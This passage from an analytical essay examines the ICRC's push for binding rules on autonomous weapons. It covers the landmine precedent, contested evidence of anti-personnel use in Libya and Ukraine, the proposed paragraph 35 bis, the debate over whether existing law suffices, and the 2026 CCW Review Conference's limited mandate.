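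The ICRC defends the line mainly by pointing to landmines. In its 2025 paper, it notes that states first restricted mines in a 1980 protocol to the CCW and quickly found it insufficient. The amended protocol of 1996 added fencing, monitoring and other measures to protect civilians, and limited how long mines could stay active. In 1997 a large majority of states decided that these rules were still not enough for mines that a person sets off, and banned them. They did not ban anti-vehicle mines, although a mine that destroys a truck can kill everyone in it. The treaty therefore bans mines based on what triggers them rather than on who dies, and the ICRC wants the same distinction for AWS.

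It cites other rules that protect people more than objects, including the bans on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand in the body. These rules show that states can forbid the use of a technology against people while still using it against equipment. But they concern the kind of injury a weapon causes, and a soldier killed by an AWS may have the same wounds as one killed by a remotely piloted drone. Only the mine precedent concerns how a weapon comes to strike a particular person.

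A mine is a very simple AWS, but the analogy has limits. Mines stay in the ground after a war ends, and many can detect only pressure. A loitering munition with an hour's fuel does not stay active for years, and its sensors can distinguish more kinds of objects. States also banned anti-personnel mines after long experience of the harm they did, and there is no comparable record for newer anti-personnel AWS. The analogy still holds for the failure of restrictions, because states spent 17 years trying to make anti-personnel mines acceptable through conditions of use, and most gave up.

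The precedent has also weakened politically. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty, and in 2025 five parties that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they would leave it. Governments that want mines back to stop an invasion are unlikely to accept a ban on autonomous weapons that might do the same job more selectively.

### Whether such weapons are already in use

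The ICRC presents the ban as a way to write existing practice into law. In May 2021 it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people other than landmines, and in 2025 it still said that autonomous weapons were being used against objects rather than people.

Two months before the 2021 position, a UN panel of experts published a report on Libya that seemed to contradict it. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the British advocacy group Article 36, reproduces the relevant passage. According to the panel, in March 2020 drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish loitering munition, "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

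The passage does not establish that a weapon operating autonomously attacked people. The word "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or an ordinary drone made any particular strike, and "remotely engaged" suggests that an operator was involved in at least some. The sentence about programming describes what the munition could do, not whether it was in that mode when it struck. The passage reports no deaths, and the targets included convoys, so the weapons may have been targeting vehicles. The ICRC cites the same UN report in 2025, but only to support a general trend towards more types of target and more offensive weapons.

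The more recent evidence is mostly about Ukraine. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, says that armies are now deploying AWS on the battlefield there. Human Rights Watch wrote in September 2026 of "growing reports" of such deployments. Panama's delegate told the GGE's final session that "these weapons are being used", according to the United Nations transcript. None of the three says that the weapons selected people as targets. Al-Monitor (2026) called the weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza "semi-autonomous", a term that can include drones whose operators choose the targets.

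It is established that armies use AWS against objects and that anti-personnel mines kill people. Newer AWS are at most alleged to have searched for people and killed them, and the Libyan report is the closest thing to evidence of this. The absence of a proven case is not very reassuring, because a drone that chose its own victim may leave the same wreckage as one whose operator chose. The ICRC's description of present practice may already be out of date without anyone being able to show it. If such weapons are already in use, that would not refute the case for a ban, since states banned anti-personnel mines after decades of use, but it would make a ban harder to obtain.

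### Paragraph 35 bis

The GGE's 2026 draft did not ban anti-personnel AWS. An earlier version had dealt with them indirectly, by allowing AWS to target only objects that are military by nature. Stop Killer Robots (2025) pointed out that such a rule leaves no room for targeting people, though the coalition wanted an explicit rule as well. Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban in January in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), and so did some other participants in the consultations early that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By July the draft no longer contained the restriction on targets either.

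In August the ICRC proposed to fill the gap with a new paragraph, 35 bis. It would prohibit "in all circumstances" the development and use of LAWS whose design or manner of use causes them to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also cover any LAWS whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The first part closely follows the language of the 1997 mine ban treaty. Its literal wording would cover anti-personnel mines if the instrument's description of LAWS included them, and states outside the 1997 treaty would almost certainly notice this.

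The wording clearly does not cover a weapon that targets tanks, because a tank's profile does not represent a person. It is less clear about a soldier on a motorcycle, whose outline is partly human. It would not cover a weapon that targets pickup trucks to kill the fighters inside. The ICRC's other proposed addition, the restriction to military objectives by nature, would stop that weapon, so an army could evade either rule fairly easily without the other.

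Support for this ban has been much narrower than support for regulation in general. Of the 58 submissions to the UN Secretary-General counted in Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation, but only 12 mentioned a need to ban AWS that target people. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) reports that Morris Tidball-Binz, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended in 2024 that states prohibit "certain anti-personnel uses", a narrower ban than the ICRC wants. Article 36, which considers the ban critical, thought it was unlikely to be added to the draft soon.

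The governments most likely to resist the ban have mainly argued against any new law. Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough, according to Al-Monitor. A philanthropic group quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) also named India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. In March 2026, some delegations still rejected concepts such as human control because they do not appear in existing IHL (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan replied that the test should be whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century. The objection to new law would apply more strongly to paragraph 35 bis, which forbids some attacks that IHL may now allow, but it does not answer the ICRC's point about soldiers who are trying to surrender.

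The ICRC also worries that if armies develop anti-personnel AWS, police and other security forces may use them outside war. Human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires when someone matches a profile leaves little room to try other means first. Stop Killer Robots adds that developers can reduce bias in such software but cannot eliminate it, so people who already face discrimination would be in the greatest danger. At the GGE's final session, according to the United Nations transcript, Israel wanted the draft's paragraph on the use of LAWS to mention only the applicable IHL, to avoid importing obligations from other bodies of law. Panama and Bangladesh wanted it to cover international law more broadly, including human rights. A ban on development would make that dispute less important, because it would also keep these weapons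 from reaching police.

Armed groups are a harder problem. The ICRC expects that they too could acquire, modify and misuse anti-personnel AWS, and it mentions criminal and terrorist use. In 2021 it listed hand-held armed quadcopters with facial recognition among the systems that could become autonomous weapons. A group that can buy a drone and adapt its software could make such a weapon without waiting for an army to develop it. A treaty could at least stop states from supplying these groups, but paragraph 35 bis mentions only development and use. The 1997 mine ban also covers production, stockpiling and transfer.

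## Whether new binding law is needed, and what became of the 2026 deadline

States could adopt almost every limit the ICRC proposes as a guideline or national policy, but the ICRC wants a treaty. It agrees with the governments opposing one that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. The main reason for a treaty, which Guterres and Spoljaric gave in their *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* on 5 October 2023, is that states can hold different views about how the general rules apply unless they have a specific agreement. They therefore called for new rules that "clarify and strengthen existing law".

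Clarifying the law and strengthening it are different requests. The legal scholar Sari and the ICRC disagree over whether a machine may do part of the verification, so the law on this point needs clarifying. An army that followed Sari could launch weapons the ICRC considers unlawful, and a treaty could settle the matter. But if Sari is right about existing law, a treaty on the ICRC's lines would change the law, even if it were presented as a clarification. The proposed ban on AWS that target people would strengthen the law, since IHL may now allow some of the attacks the ban would forbid.

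The ICRC also thinks existing law does not address the ethical objection. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology". The rules on distinction and proportionality govern whom an army may attack and how much harm it may cause. A weapon could comply with both and still kill without anyone having chosen the victim, so a government that shares Hinds's objection needs a new rule.

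### Banning a weapon early

The ICRC wants states to agree a binding treaty before their armies come to depend on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* cited the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995, before the lasers were widely used. In a much older precedent, a group of mostly European states renounced small exploding projectiles at St Petersburg in 1868. Russia had invited them, although its own army had developed an exploding bullet.

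Both earlier bans covered a narrow kind of weapon that armies could do without. Autonomy is a way of operating many kinds of weapon, and its military advantages are much larger. It is also late for prevention. The ICRC opens its June paper by warning that autonomous weapons "are here" and spreading fast. The precedents best fit the proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. In August 2026, The Irish Times carried a Reuters report that there was still no known use of fully autonomous weapons against human targets.

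### Whether existing law is enough

In September 2026, Russia told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States made a fuller case in a working paper of 4 November, summarised in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It argued that IHL already covers AWS and that nobody has shown that they are inherently indiscriminate. It added that states can adopt and update nonbinding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it.

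There is a serious argument that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law is deliberately general, and it has covered many new weapons without a treaty for each. A commander who uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a military objective already breaks the law, and legal reviews should catch bad designs earlier. Rules that name a technology can also become outdated. The joint call of 2023 described letting machine-learning algorithms control autonomous weapons as "an unacceptably dangerous proposition". A treaty based on a literal reading of that phrase would now ban most autonomous weapons that recognise targets from images.

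National reviews are hard to rely on because they are few and secret. Austria warned the September meeting of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The United States itself told the same meeting that the expert group needed more time to work out how existing IHL rules apply to these weapons, and when and how states should review modified ones. That concedes much of the ICRC's premise but doesn't settle whether the answers have to be binding.

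The nonbinding route is not obviously faster, either. The United States proposed five more years of work on a nonbinding instrument, while seven other states wanted to negotiate a binding one in one year. The complaint about separate regimes applies to every weapons treaty, including the CCW's own protocols, which bind only the states that accept them. The point about updating is stronger, because amending a treaty is slow. In September, Norway and Switzerland sensibly answered that states should aim for binding rules but leave room for nonbinding measures alongside them.

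### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

The United States also argued in November that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". Russia said something similar in September. Suppose an army wants to destroy tanks hidden in a wood beside a village. With unguided artillery, it might fire dozens of shells into the wood, and some would hit houses. A munition that attacks only objects with the shape and heat of a tank might destroy the tanks with far fewer explosions. On this view, a treaty that forbade the munition would make the villagers less safe.

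The ICRC replied in its June paper that promoters of new weapons often claim they will be more precise, yet today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is poor evidence that autonomous weapons would do worse than weapons controlled by people. According to NPR, the UN attributed 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, but people still controlled those drones remotely. The figure shows that precise weapons do not protect civilians from operators who choose the wrong targets or do not care.

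The ICRC gave a much better reply in 2021, that the real comparison is between people who choose their targets and people who do not. The sensor that recognises a tank can go into a munition whose operator confirms the target through a camera, so that both the better sensor and a person's judgement protect the village. Most of the humanitarian benefit comes from the sensor, which does not require autonomy.

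But an operator needs a working link. If the enemy jams it, the army may have to choose between shells and an autonomous munition. The ICRC's limits would allow the munition to target tanks, which are military objectives by nature, but would forbid its use near the village because civilians are present. IHL might forbid the shelling too, if the expected harm to the villagers were excessive. If it did not, the army could shell instead, and the ICRC's rules could leave the villagers worse off. This case may not be rare, since jamming is one of the main reasons armies want AWS. The ICRC has no good answer beyond its general doubt that users can foresee what an AWS will hit.

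### Whether a treaty would bind the powers that matter

Singapore, which is not hostile to a treaty, made this objection better than the treaty's opponents did. It told the September meeting that many would consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but that it would hardly be effective without the states most capable of developing and using lethal autonomous weapons systems. Those states include the United States and Russia. A treaty that bound only their potential victims and some of their allies might weaken the armies that obey the law most carefully.

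The ICRC's June paper responds by citing biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as weapons that states have successfully banned or restricted. The last two examples support Singapore's position as much as the ICRC's, because the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. The mine ban changed the behaviour of many other armies, but it has not ended the use of mines.

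Supporters of a treaty must therefore choose between negotiating in the CCW, where decisions require consensus and the major powers would have to accept the terms, and writing stronger rules outside it that those powers will probably ignore for years. Supporters of the mine ban took the second route. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa all warned in September against moving or splitting the work, though South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate and Russia did not. The ICRC chose the CCW and asked for a new protocol there.

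### The deadline moves

In their joint call of 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric urged states to conclude negotiations by 2026. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. A second followed in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both. In December 2025, the United States, Russia and Israel voted against a third, which passed by 164 votes to 6. The opponents were isolated, but resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

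The deadline slipped. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025, the ICRC (2025) urged states to start negotiations as soon as possible in 2026. In an August 2026 working paper for the GGE, it asked for a mandate to negotiate in 2027. On 25 August, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal and warned that the world might soon cross "a moral red line" by letting machines target people on their own, The Irish Times reported. They now wanted negotiations to start that November, the month of the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference.

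### What the expert group agreed

Since 2023 the GGE had worked under a mandate to formulate, by consensus, "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It met formally for 30 days over three years. The report it adopted on 4 September describes what LAWS are, confirms that IHL applies to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. It also lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. According to the ICRC, the report affirms that no one can transfer accountability to a machine. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus what to do next.

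The final text no longer included the prohibition on LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, which the ICRC's August working paper had called essential. Brazil and the ICRC both pointed out the omission at the September meeting. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC called the report a "missed opportunity" because it mostly recalls general rules instead of giving operational guidance to developers and users of the weapons, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

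Each side could cite the report in support of its own plan. Brazil, speaking for a group of 47 states, and the African parties wanted to turn the elements into a treaty. Israel stressed that the report left the nature of the result open. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Russia hoped the group would remain a forum for discussions. The ICRC's delegate said repeatedly that the old mandate was finished, and called creating the instrument the only sensible next step.

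### The Review Conference

On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate. According to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), they proposed three sessions totalling 25 days in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. The United Kingdom did not join them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within a year. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the responsible committee, had said in September that it wanted a mandate bold enough for real progress and balanced enough for broad support.

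The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia held it up on the first day by objecting to the agenda. The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and delegations were arguing over whether a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.

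On Friday night the majority made several concessions. It first replaced the "protocol" with an instrument that would have binding and nonbinding provisions and be presumed to be a protocol, then dropped that presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposed mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

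The conference then adopted a mandate to elaborate an instrument by consensus. States have two years, and the instrument may or may not be legally binding. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention against cybercrime, and the committee produced one, but its mandate had specified a convention from the start. The CCW's previous Review Conference, in 2021, adopted a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures", as Human Rights Watch's *killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) recorded. Moving from possible measures to an instrument is progress, though very slow.

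### Who blocked a treaty mandate

News reports disagreed about who was responsible. The Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), attributed the collapse to Russian objections. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), said that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia" and that activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. The Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), named the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed both countries.

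These accounts can be reconciled. Russia seems to have made the final objections, in a closed meeting where its delegation reportedly insisted it had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States had opposed a binding treaty before the conference began, and its five-year proposal also moved the bargaining away from one. Since any of the 128 parties can block a decision, Russia's refusal was enough on its own, and the United States never had to show whether it would have blocked a treaty mandate alone.

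Neither the United States nor Russia got everything it wanted. The United States had asked for five years and a nonbinding result, but accepted two years and left open whether the result would be binding. Russia had wanted a forum for discussions, but got a group assigned to write an instrument. The supporters of a treaty lost more, since the 50 states did not get their mandate to negotiate a protocol and the seven did not get their one-year deadline.

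The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, called the result "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised it as an achievement but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, and renewed its call for one. On 24 November Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, made the same argument to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States also have vetoes.
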